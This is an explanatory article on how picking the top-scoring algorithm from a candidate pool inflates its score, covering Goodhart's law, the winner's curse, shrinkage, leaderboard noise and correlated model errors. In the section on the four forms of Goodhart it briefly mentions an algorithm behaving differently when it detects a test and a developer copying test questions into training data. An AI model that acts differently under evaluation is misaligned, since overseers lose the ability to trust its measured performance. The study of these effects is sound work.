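# Choosing the Top-Scoring Algorithm: How the Size and Make-up of the Candidate Pool Shape Goodhart Effects

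## Choosing an algorithm by its test score

Choosing an algorithm by its test score means running several algorithms on the same test and keeping the one that scores highest. Engineers use this method to choose machine-learning models and prompts, and traders use it to choose strategies. It usually finds a decent algorithm, but the top score tends to overstate how good that algorithm is, and occasionally the method picks one that does well on the test and badly everywhere else. How often either problem occurs depends on the number and kinds of algorithms tested.

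People usually call this problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, warned in 1975 that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, divided the law into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In causal Goodhart, someone acts directly on a measure and raises it without raising what it was supposed to track. Garrabrant gave an example where this cannot happen. Someone wants an algorithm that does well on random inputs, and chooses between algorithms by their results on some test inputs. Causal Goodhart cannot occur here because choosing an algorithm does not change its performance.

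A commenter replied that regressional Goodhart can affect the choice of an algorithm by its test score. The model with the best test result probably did well partly by chance, and chance plays a larger part as the number of models grows, which is why practitioners hold back a second set of test data. This is compatible with Garrabrant's claim about causal Goodhart, which covers only people who choose among algorithms, not those who train one on the test. Garrabrant had listed the winner's curse, the tendency of a winning score to be too high, as a regressional effect, and had recommended a second measure with independent errors to correct for it.

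### Scores, true quality and error

Some notation makes the exchange easier to follow. Each algorithm in the running is a *candidate*. The *pool* is every candidate whose score the chooser compared, including those that nobody reports afterwards, and n is their number. The *score* U is the measured number that ranks the candidates. *True quality* V is what the chooser wants, such as average performance on all future inputs. The *error* X is the score minus the true quality, so that

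U = V + X.

This equation holds for any test, however bad, because X is defined as U minus V. It doesn't imply that X is independent of V or that X is due to luck. Some error is luck, since a test of 500 questions may happen to suit one candidate, and some comes from a flaw in the test, such as a wrong answer key or a grader that scores long answers too highly. Testing again with new questions from the same source exposes a lucky candidate but doesn't correct the grader's bias.

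*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a stylised case of the second kind. A decision-maker fits a model to predict how well each possible treatment will work, then picks the treatment with the best prediction. The model is accurate on average, the historical data came from randomly assigned treatments, and the decision-maker even splits the sample between fitting and evaluation. Yet the chosen treatment's predicted performance is illusory, and its realised performance is zero. The model makes its largest errors where data are sparse, and picking the highest prediction selects for those errors. Low average error across a pool is therefore weak evidence that the error for the top-scoring candidate is low.

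### Better than average, best, or believable?

People who ask whether a selection "worked" may be asking whether the winner is better than a candidate picked at random, whether it is the best in the pool, or whether its score is believable. An invented pool of three algorithms, scored out of 100, shows how the answers can differ.

| Candidate | True quality V | Error X | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|
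| A | 70 | −1 | 69 |
| B | 68 | +6 | 74 |
| C | 60 | +1 | 61 |

Algorithm B wins with a score of 74. Its true quality is 68, which is 2 points above the pool average of 66 that a random pick would get on average, but 2 points below A's. B is good enough for someone who wanted a decent algorithm, but it will fall 6 points short if they promised a client a performance of 74.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, draw closely related distinctions for A/B tests, experiments in which different groups of people receive different versions of something, such as a web page. They call the winner's score minus its own true mean the *selective* winner's curse; this is the quantity that the word *inflation* will stand for from here on. The winner's score minus the true mean of the best option is the *global* winner's curse. *Regret* is what the chooser loses by not having picked the best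 option. The three obey an identity:

selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret.

For algorithm B the numbers are 6 − 4 = 2.

Regret depends only on which candidate the chooser picks, not on the score reported for it. Subtracting 5 points from every score in the pool would make B's score far more believable but wouldn't change regret. The best procedure for choosing a candidate can therefore be poor for estimating how good it is. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found that ranking by uncorrected scores was best for keeping regret low. The uncorrected score was the best estimate of the winner's quality only when the options differed a lot. When the options were close, cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose and another to estimate, gave better estimates. When the options were all equally good, regret didn't matter because any choice was as good as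 another, but the winner's score was still too high.

When the alternative is an algorithm already in use, the first question becomes whether the winner beats it. Corrections for inflation typically make the estimate noisier, as Berman and colleagues point out, sometimes so noisy that nobody can tell whether switching is worthwhile. Without a correction, though, the estimate can be inflated even in a pool of one, because comparing a single candidate with a threshold is already a form of selection. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a single proposed change that makes a system worse by an amount e, measured with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is also e. The average error across all measurements is zero, but the chooser accepts the change only when it appears to be an improvement, and the average error among those accepted measurements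 is about 1.53e.

### The four forms in a pool of algorithms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the four forms more formally. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and a proxy for it. In their model, a "regulator" has a goal but sees only the proxy, and permits only those states of the world where the proxy exceeds some threshold. Here the regulator is the chooser, the states are candidates, the goal is V and the proxy is U. Keeping the top score out of n works much like a threshold that rises as n grows.

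*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score selects for error as well as quality. In the simplest model, the score is true quality plus normally distributed error, so a candidate with a very high score probably has high quality and probably also a large positive error.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the usual link between score and quality fails among the highest-scoring candidates. The test may be a simplification that works for ordinary candidates but not for extreme ones, or the extreme candidates may be different in kind, like a program that has stored the expected outputs instead of computing them. Garrabrant illustrates this with a bounded region of possible candidates in which those with the very highest scores have middling quality.

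*Causal* Goodhart requires the chooser to intervene. For example, a developer who copies test questions into a candidate's training data raises its score but may not change its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant also include interventions on a common cause of score and quality. A teacher who drills general test-taking skill, for instance, improves the results on two different tests and makes each result less informative about the other.

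*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with different goals who knows how the chooser will choose. A supplier might tune submissions to a public test, or the algorithm might behave differently when it detects a test. The adversary doesn't have to alter any scores. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, an agent makes its own selection before the regulator does, favouring states in which the regulator's error is correlated with the agent's goal. When the regulator then selects for high scores, it also selects for large errors, and so unknowingly serves the agent's goal.

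### The dispute over the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critical reply to Garrabrant's scheme, argues that the first of these forms, regressional Goodhart, does not belong on the list. Its example is height as a measure of basketball ability. The tallest person is not the best player, but players of seven feet are still better on average than players of six feet three. Height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a measure at the top. If "regressional Goodhart" means only that people who measure imperfectly also optimise imperfectly, the critic thinks it is too obvious to need a law, and would keep Goodhart's name for failures beyond this unavoidable shortfall.

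History offers this side some mixed support. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy. The money supply had kept a fairly stable relation to prices and economic activity, but that relation broke down when the authorities tried to steer by it. Goodhart's claim is about stand-ins for things one cannot observe directly, so it does not cover every target. A thermostat targets the temperature, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. A test whose questions are a fair sample of future inputs looks more like the thermostat than like the money supply. Davies treats deliberate gaming as a separate and wider problem. Manheim's later *Building less-flawed metrics* similarly credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with the point about people exploiting metrics, and Goodhart with the point that inference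 breaks down when rules change.

Goodhart's own recent work focuses on gaming. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction rule to clean data and publishes it, after which people alter their own data, at some cost, to obtain a better prediction. "Goodhart bias" is the amount by which the predictions rise as a result, and it shrinks towards zero as the cost of manipulation rises. A pool of finished algorithms that cannot react to the test would have no Goodhart bias in this sense, however large n was and however inflated the winner's score.

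Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional form the most fundamental of the four forms of Goodhart's law, because it occurs with any imperfect measure. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, go further and propose a single mechanism, "proxy failure", behind examples from economics, neuroscience and ecology. The mechanism doesn't require anyone to intend it. If a system selects on a proxy, and there are many ways to produce the proxy without serving the goal, even random sampling will eventually find some of them. A large pool of algorithms fits this description well. But this supports the extremal form more than the regressional one, since it relies on some candidates having found a way to raise their score without serving the goal, which noise alone doesn't provide.

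The most useful evidence is a mathematical result in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). The paper studies what happens when quality and error are both normally distributed and a chooser admits only candidates with scores above a threshold, then keeps raising the threshold. As long as quality varies more than error, the average quality of the admitted candidates rises without limit, while the correlation between their scores and their quality falls to zero. For example, if error is independent of quality and has half its variance, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.82 over the whole pool. Among candidates more than two standard deviations above the mean score, the correlation is only about 0.43, yet their average quality is 1.9 standard deviations above the pool's. The paper calls this combination "benign" Goodhart. It distinguishes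 it from a weak form, in which average quality stops short of its maximum, and a strong form, in which average quality falls to its minimum.

The two sides are answering different questions. A higher score still indicates a better candidate, as the critic says, and that is what matters for beating a random pick. The reply concedes in passing that correlations drop within a narrow range of scores, but sets the fact aside. The defenders are right that the score is a poor guide to which of the top few candidates is best, and that the winning score is too high. Keeping the name "regressional Goodhart" seems harmless, provided nobody infers from it that choosing the top score makes things worse.

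The other complaint concerns the adversarial form. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this class is far broader than the rest, and that its definition refers to agents while the others refer mostly to statistics. It includes a reward whose maximum lies in the wrong place, a reward that pushes the wrong way locally, and an executive who falsifies earnings. It is also hard to tell in practice which cases are adversarial. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* considers people who agree more readily with the powerful. The case seems adversarial if they are deliberately trying to influence the powerful person and regressional if they merely defer to status, though the distortion is much the same. Manheim, replying to the first critic, accepted that the adversarial class was less clear than the others. He added that failures among several agents are really single-agent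 failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" names a cause, and the damage in the scores takes one of the other three forms. This reading is workable for a pool of algorithms, and it suggests asking separately who or what put a misleading candidate into the pool and how its score misleads.

### Language-model samples as a pool

Evidence about pools of whole algorithms is hard to collect, because each algorithm may take weeks to build and its true quality may never become known. Answers from a language model are a convenient substitute. In a procedure called *best-of-n*, a model answers the same question n times, a scorer rates each answer, and the experimenter keeps the highest-rated one. Each answer is a candidate, the rating is U, and V is whatever the rating was meant to capture, such as correctness. The experimenter can repeat the draw and change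 n, for example from ten to ten thousand, while holding everything else fixed.

The arithmetic of selection carries over because it doesn't depend on what the candidates are. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* analyzes a loop in which a language model proposes K changes to a system and the one with the highest measured score advances. The winner's expected true lead over the average proposal is a fixed fraction of its measured lead. That fraction is the *reliability* of the scores, the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. In the simplest case the result is the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. Given comparable assumptions, the equation should apply to trading strategies as well as to cattle and proposed code changes.

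The analogy is weak because real algorithms often don't meet those assumptions. Best-of-n draws its candidates independently from one source, so n is the number of independent attempts. Algorithms that compete for a real job often share code, training data or a common ancestor, and twenty near-copies offer much less variety than twenty separate attempts. Developers also look at early scores before deciding what to build next, which independent sampling rules out. Pools can also be larger when candidates are easy to produce. A pool of ten thousand answers includes extreme scoring errors that a company comparing six expensive models may never encounter.

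The errors can also have different origins. An algorithm's score is usually an average over a limited set of test inputs, so part of its error comes from which inputs happened to be chosen. The score for a single answer to a single question involves no such average, so its error is mostly the scorer's misjudgement, and scoring the answer again the same way may well repeat it. Experiments on ranked samples are therefore most informative about flawed tests. For tests that are sound but short, the older statistics of noisy measurement are more useful.

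## Why the winner's score is inflated, and by how much

Suppose a test is short but its questions are a fair sample of future inputs. If the chooser repeated the test many times with fresh questions, each candidate's average score would approach its true quality. Each candidate's score is therefore unbiased, but the winner's score is still too high on average.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name in decision analysis. It showed that a decision-maker who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even when every estimate is unbiased. The paper's "expected disappointment" is the winner's average inflation, or the average of U − V for the winner. For a pool of algorithms, "optimizer's curse" and "winner's curse" therefore mean the same thing.

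The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in one line. Let w be the winner and b the candidate with the highest true quality. Then

U_w − V_w ≥ U_w − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b.

The left inequality holds because V_b is at least V_w, and the right one because U_w is at least U_b. The last expression is the error of one fixed candidate, which averages zero on a sound test, so the winner's inflation averages zero or more. The middle expression is the global winner's curse, which equals the inflation minus the regret, V_b − V_w.

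The proof does not require normal distributions, independent errors or equally precise scores. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) add that the average inflation is strictly positive whenever the winner might not be the best candidate.

The fault lies in the estimate and not in the choice, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

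### Auctions and regression to the mean

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where many bidders estimate the value of one object and the most optimistic bidder tends to overpay. Thaler (1988) describes 48 auctions of jars that were each worth $8. The bidders' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners overpaid by about $2 on average even though bidders generally guessed too low. When someone chooses an algorithm, one person estimates the value of many objects, but the arithmetic is similar.

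The winner's curse is regression to the mean at the top of a ranking. Regression to the mean is the tendency of anything with an extreme score to score less extremely when measured again. It also affects the runner-up, and it works in reverse at the bottom of a ranking, where scores are too low on average. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) study the effect at every position on leaderboards, the public rankings of language models by test score, in *SOTA or Luck?*.

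### The normal case, step by step

To calculate the inflation, suppose that true quality is normally distributed across the pool with standard deviation s, and that the errors are normally distributed with average zero and standard deviation e. Suppose also that the errors are independent of quality and of one another, although the errors of algorithms that share code or test questions are often correlated. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have standard deviation √(s² + e²).

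The next ingredient is the height of the top score. Take n draws from a standard normal distribution, which has average 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest draw is below x only if all n draws are, and the probability of that is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw is below x. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest draw, and averaging x over that density gives its expected value:

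M(n) = ∫ x · n Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the corresponding integral for every rank. A computer can evaluate it easily, and Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a shortcut that works for pools of up to a hundred million: M(n) is close to (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. The exact values are 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A hundredfold increase in the pool only about doubles the expected maximum.

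The winner's score therefore exceeds the pool's average by M(n) · √(s² + e²), on average. To see how much of that lead is real, consider the best prediction of a candidate's quality from its score. With normal distributions the prediction is a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of score and quality divided by the variance of the scores. The covariance is s², because the error is independent of quality. The slope is then

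reliability = s² / (s² + e²).

By the breeder's equation, the winner's expected true lead is this fraction of its lead in score. The rest of the lead in score is inflation, which equals M(n) · e² / √(s² + e²).

### A test with 400 questions

An example pool contains algorithms that answer about 70% of questions correctly, each tested on 400 questions. A single right-or-wrong answer has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the standard deviation of the error in a score is √(0.21 / 400), or 2.29 percentage points. If true quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability is 4 / (4 + 5.25), or 0.43. The table gives average results in percentage points, with each lead measured from the pool's average.

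| Candidates | Winner's lead in score | Winner's true lead | Inflation | True lead of the best candidate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 2.2 |

Every value in the table grows with the pool. Testing 1,000 candidates instead of ten yields a winner that is 2.3 points better, but its score overstates its quality by 2.9 points more. The share of the lead that is real stays at 43% because the reliability does not depend on n.

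If the candidates are more alike, with a standard deviation in true quality of 0.5 points instead of 2, and the test is unchanged, the reliability falls to about 0.05. In a pool of 100, the winner then leads the average by 5.9 points, of which 0.3 are real and 5.6 are inflation. The inflation is not much more than the 4.3 points in the more varied pool, but the real gain is only one-twelfth as large. The make-up of the pool therefore mainly affects the real gain here.

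The chooser cannot tell from the size of the winner's lead over the pool average which kind of pool produced it. The lead averages 7.6 points both in a pool of 100 candidates whose quality varies by 2 points and in a pool of 1,000 whose quality varies by 0.5. The winner's true quality is above average by 3.3 points in the smaller pool and by about 0.35 in the larger.

The spread of all the scores is more informative. Noise alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 2.29 points, but the standard deviation is 3.04 in the varied pool and 2.35 in the uniform one. The chooser can estimate s² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores. This estimate is rough, because with 100 candidates the measured variance is typically off by about 14%. In the uniform pool, the variance is 5.5, give or take 0.8, compared with 5.25 from noise alone, so the chooser could not rule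 out that all the candidates are equally good.

Reliability does not depend on n. In the varied pool, a candidate that scores 78 has an expected quality of about 73.5, whether it was the only candidate tested or beat 999 others. If the chooser already knows the average and spread of quality, and the errors are independent, the rivals' scores give no information about this candidate's luck. A larger pool does make the chooser more likely to see a score of 78. Discounting a winner more heavily because it beat many rivals is therefore right when the chooser has no idea of the pool's spread, but it corrects for the same luck twice if the chooser has already used the spread to adjust the score.

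The same formulas can help in choosing between more candidates and more questions. Testing 100 candidates on 400 questions each takes 40,000 answers. Testing 1,000 candidates instead takes 400,000 answers and raises the winner's true lead from 3.3 to 4.3 points. Keeping 100 candidates and giving each 1,600 questions takes only 160,000 answers, raises the true lead from 3.3 to 4.4 points, and cuts the inflation from 4.3 points to 1.4. Adding candidates is the better choice when the test is already reliable, because more questions would then remove little error.

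### Why real differences reduce the inflation

For a given amount of noise, the winner's score is most inflated when all the candidates are equally good. The candidate with the largest error then always wins, so the inflation equals the largest error in the pool. When candidates differ in quality, a better one with a smaller error sometimes wins instead.

Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three candidates whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the candidates are equally good, the average inflation is 0.85. When their true values are evenly spaced, a distance Δ apart, the inflation shrinks as Δ grows, but more slowly than the original paper reported, because a simulation error made its figures too low. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the corrected figures. With Δ = 1, the inflation is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published, and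 the chooser picks the best candidate 73% of the time. With Δ = 3, the inflation is 0.07 and the chooser picks the best candidate 98% of the time.

de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, explain the pattern by following the test one question at a time. Imagine that several algorithms have answered some questions and the chooser may either commit to the current leader or wait for one more question. Waiting has a value, because the lead might change hands. This value, the "selection premium", is largest when the algorithms are tied and zero when the leader is too far ahead for one question to matter. With equally good candidates, the sum of the premiums over all the questions is exactly the winner's expected surplus of correct answers due to luck.

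When some candidates are truly better than others, the winner tends to need less luck, so its score is less inflated. de la Pena and colleagues prove that the winner's expected surplus over the truly best candidate cannot exceed the surplus in a pool of equally good candidates with the same noise. Their theorem concerns the global winner's curse, but the argument about the largest error gives the same limit for inflation. They also show that, when all candidates are equally good, the surplus in correct answers grows with the square root of the number of questions. The surplus in percentage score therefore shrinks with the square root, so a test four times as long halves the inflation.

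### Inflation on leaderboards and in road contracts

SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering on 500 tasks, shows how large the reduction can be. The snapshot that Xu and colleagues analysed ranked 173 entries, with two sharing first place at 79.2%. If all 173 were equally good and their errors independent, the formula above would predict an inflation of about 4.9 points. Xu and colleagues estimate 0.9, slightly less than two equal and independent candidates would produce. The inflation is smaller because most entries are too weak to win by luck, and because all of them face the same tasks, so much of their luck is shared.

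Even 0.9 points is a lot on this leaderboard. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them.

The estimates come from a form of bootstrap, a method that treats the test's tasks as a stand-in for all possible tasks. It repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks from the test, ranks the models on that set, and records how far the winner's score on the set exceeds the same model's score on the full test. It then scales the average excess down to the noise level of the full test. The draws are smaller than the test because, with full-sized draws, the method would treat chance gaps between closely matched models as real.

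As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. On average across the benchmarks, the correction cut the error in the top model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It removes the effect of luck in which tasks were drawn, but it would not detect a flaw that all the tasks share.

Shared flaws and selection can be hard to tell apart when only the winner's true quality becomes known. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department put out to tender between 2000 and 2014. The department usually took the lowest bid, and the projects cost $2.77 billion more than the winning bids. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute about 67% of this overrun to selection and only about 24% to contractors bidding too low in general, with the rest unexplained.

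The estimate of selection's share is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 49% to 82%. It relies on assumptions about the rejected bids, whose true costs are unknown, and information about the size of the errors comes largely from 131 contracts with a single bidder. In the accompanying simulations, an analyst who looked only at the chosen options would attribute all of the disappointment to systematic bias, even where selection caused more than half of it. Someone who finds that deployed algorithms regularly fall short of their test scores could make the same mistake and start repairing a sound test.

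### Why the best candidate gets harder to find

In the 400-question example, the top scorer is truly the best candidate about four times in ten when there are 10 candidates, two in ten when there are 100, and one in ten when there are 1,000. The winner's expected quality rises by 2.3 points as the pool grows from 10 to 1,000.

Larger pools contain more very good candidates, and these are closer together in quality. With 10 candidates, the best is on average 1.1 points better than the second best. With 100, the gap is about 0.7 points, while the noise in each score is still 2.29 points. The test is then less able to tell the leaders apart, but mistaking one for another loses fewer points. Regret still grows because more candidates are close enough to the best to be chosen by mistake.

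*Common Selection Scenarios*, a collection of worked selection problems, describes the same divergence but goes too far in calling the choice equivalent to random guessing in the limit. A random guess finds the best of 1,000 candidates one time in a thousand, and in this example picking the top scorer is about a hundred times as likely to find it. With 10 candidates, picking the top scorer is only four times as likely as guessing to find the best.

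Leaderboards have the same problem. When Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the top three models came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the samples. They place 13 models in a leading group whose order the benchmark cannot determine. A company that wants a good model loses little by choosing any of the top three, but there is only weak evidence that any one of them is the best.

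### Candidates measured with unequal precision

So far every score has had the same amount of noise. The correction therefore multiplies every candidate's lead by the same reliability, which leaves their order unchanged. When some candidates have had longer tests than others, their reliabilities differ, and the correction can change the order.

Suppose that algorithm A scores 80% on 50 questions and algorithm B scores 78% on 5,000. Past experience suggests that algorithms of this kind average 70%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The noise in A's score has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so its reliability is 9 / (9 + 32), or 0.22. For B the noise is 0.59 points and the reliability is 0.96. The corrected estimates are

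A: 70 + 0.22 × 10 ≈ 72.2

B: 70 + 0.96 × 8 ≈ 77.7.

B is now well ahead, and the chance that A is truly better is only about 2%. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage* because it pulls each score towards the average. The corrected estimate is a *posterior mean*, which is the expected quality given the score and the prior expectation. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. If the prior is right, the chosen option's estimate is then correct on average, so the curse disappears.

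Unequal precision is a bigger problem when there are more candidates. In a large pool, the top raw score probably belongs to a candidate with a short test, because those candidates have the widest spread of errors. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an extreme example with 20 options. Ten have true values with a standard deviation of 4, and their estimates are 2 points too high but otherwise accurate to within about 1 point. The other ten have true values with a standard deviation of 1, and their estimates are almost unbiased but have errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate probably comes from the second group, even though the best option is probably in the first.

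Removing the average bias from each group's estimates lowers the true value of the chosen option by about 0.4 on average, because it takes 2 points off the accurately measured group and almost nothing off the noisy one. Shrinkage has the opposite effect. It keeps about 94% of an estimate's lead over the average in the accurately measured group but only about 1% in the noisy group, so a noisy estimate 15 points above average is treated as only 0.15 points above.

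### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim objects that the chooser may have no good way to obtain the distributions this method requires. The objection matters because algorithm A's estimate depends mostly on the prior, but the reversal in the example is fairly robust to changes in that prior. With the prior average kept at 70%, B stays ahead unless the standard deviation of true quality exceeds about 11 points. With the standard deviation kept at 3 points, B stays ahead unless the prior average exceeds about 77%.

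A prior can be estimated from the pool if the pool is large enough. Berman and colleagues describe a version that shrinks each option's score towards the pool's average and estimates the spread of true quality from the data. They warn that the estimated spread is unreliable when there are few options. Shrinking towards the average can also undervalue an option that really is far better than the rest. Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose shrinkage factors specific to each experiment, so that the result depends less on the choice of prior.

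Ben-Haim prefers a method that needs no prior. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable quality and asks how large an error each candidate's score could have, relative to its uncertainty, with the candidate still meeting the minimum. If the minimum is 75%, A's score is 0.9 standard deviations above it and B's is more than 5, so B is the safer choice. A becomes the safer choice if the minimum is above about 77.8%, because B then has almost no margin. This method suits someone who has to meet a fixed requirement, but it can't replace shrinkage for someone who has to report the winner's quality, because it doesn't produce an estimate.

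### When a correction changes the choice

Shrinking equally precise scores towards a common average doesn't change their order. This explains how Berman and colleagues could find that uncorrected scores were best for keeping regret low, since the competing options in their main simulations had groups of equal size. The bootstrap correction for leaderboards also leaves the order unchanged, because it applies to a position in the ranking and not to a particular model. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021), in *Inference on Winners*, likewise take the winner as given and infer its quality. Berman and colleagues point out that such methods can give extremely wide intervals when the leading candidates are close.

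Differences in precision can change which algorithm we should choose, and so can differences in prior expectations. If two algorithms have the same score on the same number of questions, but one comes from a family that usually does badly, we should shrink its score towards a lower average.

The decision can also change when the alternative lies outside the pool. Suppose a company already uses an algorithm whose true quality it knows from long experience to be 75%. It tests 100 new candidates on 400 questions each, from the varied pool described above, and the winner scores 77.6%. The company would switch if it went by raw scores. But the winner's expected quality is only 73.3%, so the company should keep its current algorithm, even though the correction has not changed the order of the 100 candidates.

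## How many candidates were really compared

The calculations so far mostly assumed that n was the number of candidates actually compared and that their errors were independent. Real pools often violate both assumptions. A hundred algorithms that share most of their code make mostly the same mistakes, so luck raises the winner's score less than n = 100 suggests. And when a developer tests a hundred versions and publishes only the best, n appears to be 1, even though the published score was the highest of a hundred and may be so partly by luck.

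The *effective size* of a pool is the number of equally good candidates, with independent errors, that would give the winner the same average lead by luck. Similarity between candidates makes it smaller than the number reported, and unreported attempts make it larger.

### Errors that candidates share

Suppose the errors of any two candidates have the same correlation r. Each error then consists of a part common to the whole pool and a part of the candidate's own:

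X_i = e · (√r · Z + √(1 − r) · ξ_i),

where Z and all the ξ_i are independent standard normal draws. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the same decomposition to model the errors of language models. Z has the same value for every candidate, and adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. Only the candidates' own parts, with standard deviation e√(1 − r), can affect who wins. If the candidates are equally good, the winner's average lead over the pool is therefore M(n) · e · √(1 − r) instead of M(n) · e. A correlation of 0.75 halves it.

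The common part still affects the winner's reported score. If the test questions happen to be easy, every candidate may score 2 points too high, and comparing the candidates with one another will not reveal this.

In the earlier example of 100 varied candidates and 400 questions, a correlation of 0.75 between the candidates' errors cuts the winner's average inflation from 4.3 points to 1.4 and raises its true lead from 3.3 points to 4.4. Quadrupling the length of the test had the same effect, because it also reduced the variance of each candidate's own error to a quarter. But the longer test would have reduced the common error too, while similarity leaves every score with a common error whose standard deviation is 2 points. The example also assumes that the candidates still differ as much in true quality. Near-copies usually differ less, so the real gain from choosing among them shrinks along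 with the inflation.

With r = 0.75, a pool of 100 equally good candidates has an effective size of about 6, and a pool of 1,000 has an effective size of about 12. Effective size is different from the "effective number of votes" that researchers calculate when they average the opinions of several models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied panels of language models that judge other models' answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any panel with equally and positively correlated errors, because averaging never removes the error that the judges share. Effective size has no ceiling because shared error doesn't change how candidates rank. Nine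 candidates with the same correlation of 0.39 have an effective size of about 5 when someone picks the highest scorer.

Similarity also complicates the advice to estimate the spread of true quality by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores. The amount subtracted should be only the variance of the candidates' own errors, e²(1 − r). If r is 0.6 in the varied pool, the scores have a variance of about 6.1. Subtracting the full noise variance of 5.25 leaves 0.85, so the estimated standard deviation of quality is about 0.9 points when the true value is 2. The chooser would then shrink the scores far too much and might wrongly conclude that the candidates are all about equally good.

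### How alike real algorithms are

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs. For each of the 2,145 pairs, they recorded how often both models were right or both were wrong about the same image. The average was 85%, against 62% if models of the same accuracy had made their mistakes independently. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between two models' mistakes. A test score is an average over questions, so if the questions are a random sample, the chance errors in two models' scores have this same correlation. The winner's lead from luck would then be about 63% of what it would be in a pool of models whose mistakes were unrelated.

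Mania and colleagues calculated how many models a test set can evaluate before one of the scores is badly wrong. If the models' mistakes are independent, 50,000 images are enough to evaluate about 257,000 models with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the truth. Accounting for the similarity between models raised that number about fourfold. They also looked at models from an automated search on CIFAR-10, a smaller image test. Twenty randomly chosen models from that search agreed on 97.5% of images, a higher rate than for the ImageNet models. But independent models with the same accuracy, about 97%, would agree on 94% of images, so the implied correlation is again about 0.6.

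Mania and colleagues point out that similar models can still differ in quality. Two models that agree on 85% of images can differ in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

Researchers have since found that language models make very similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that errors were more correlated among the more accurate models. The leaders of a ranking may therefore be more alike than the field as a whole. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

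Some of these figures can't be used in place of r. Every wrong option on a multiple-choice test scores zero, so two models that miss the same question get the same score on it even if they chose different options. The 87% matters more for pooling answers. A majority vote of the 15 models got 84.3% of the legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares different models with repeated answers from one model, using rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. The average errors of two models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families, so choosing candidates from several suppliers may add less variety than it seems to. For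 repeated answers from one model, the correlation was close to zero once the model's average error on the question had been subtracted. In best-of-n sampling, that average error is common to all n answers and cannot affect their order, so the answers count as n separate attempts, at least if the scorer's mistakes are also unrelated.

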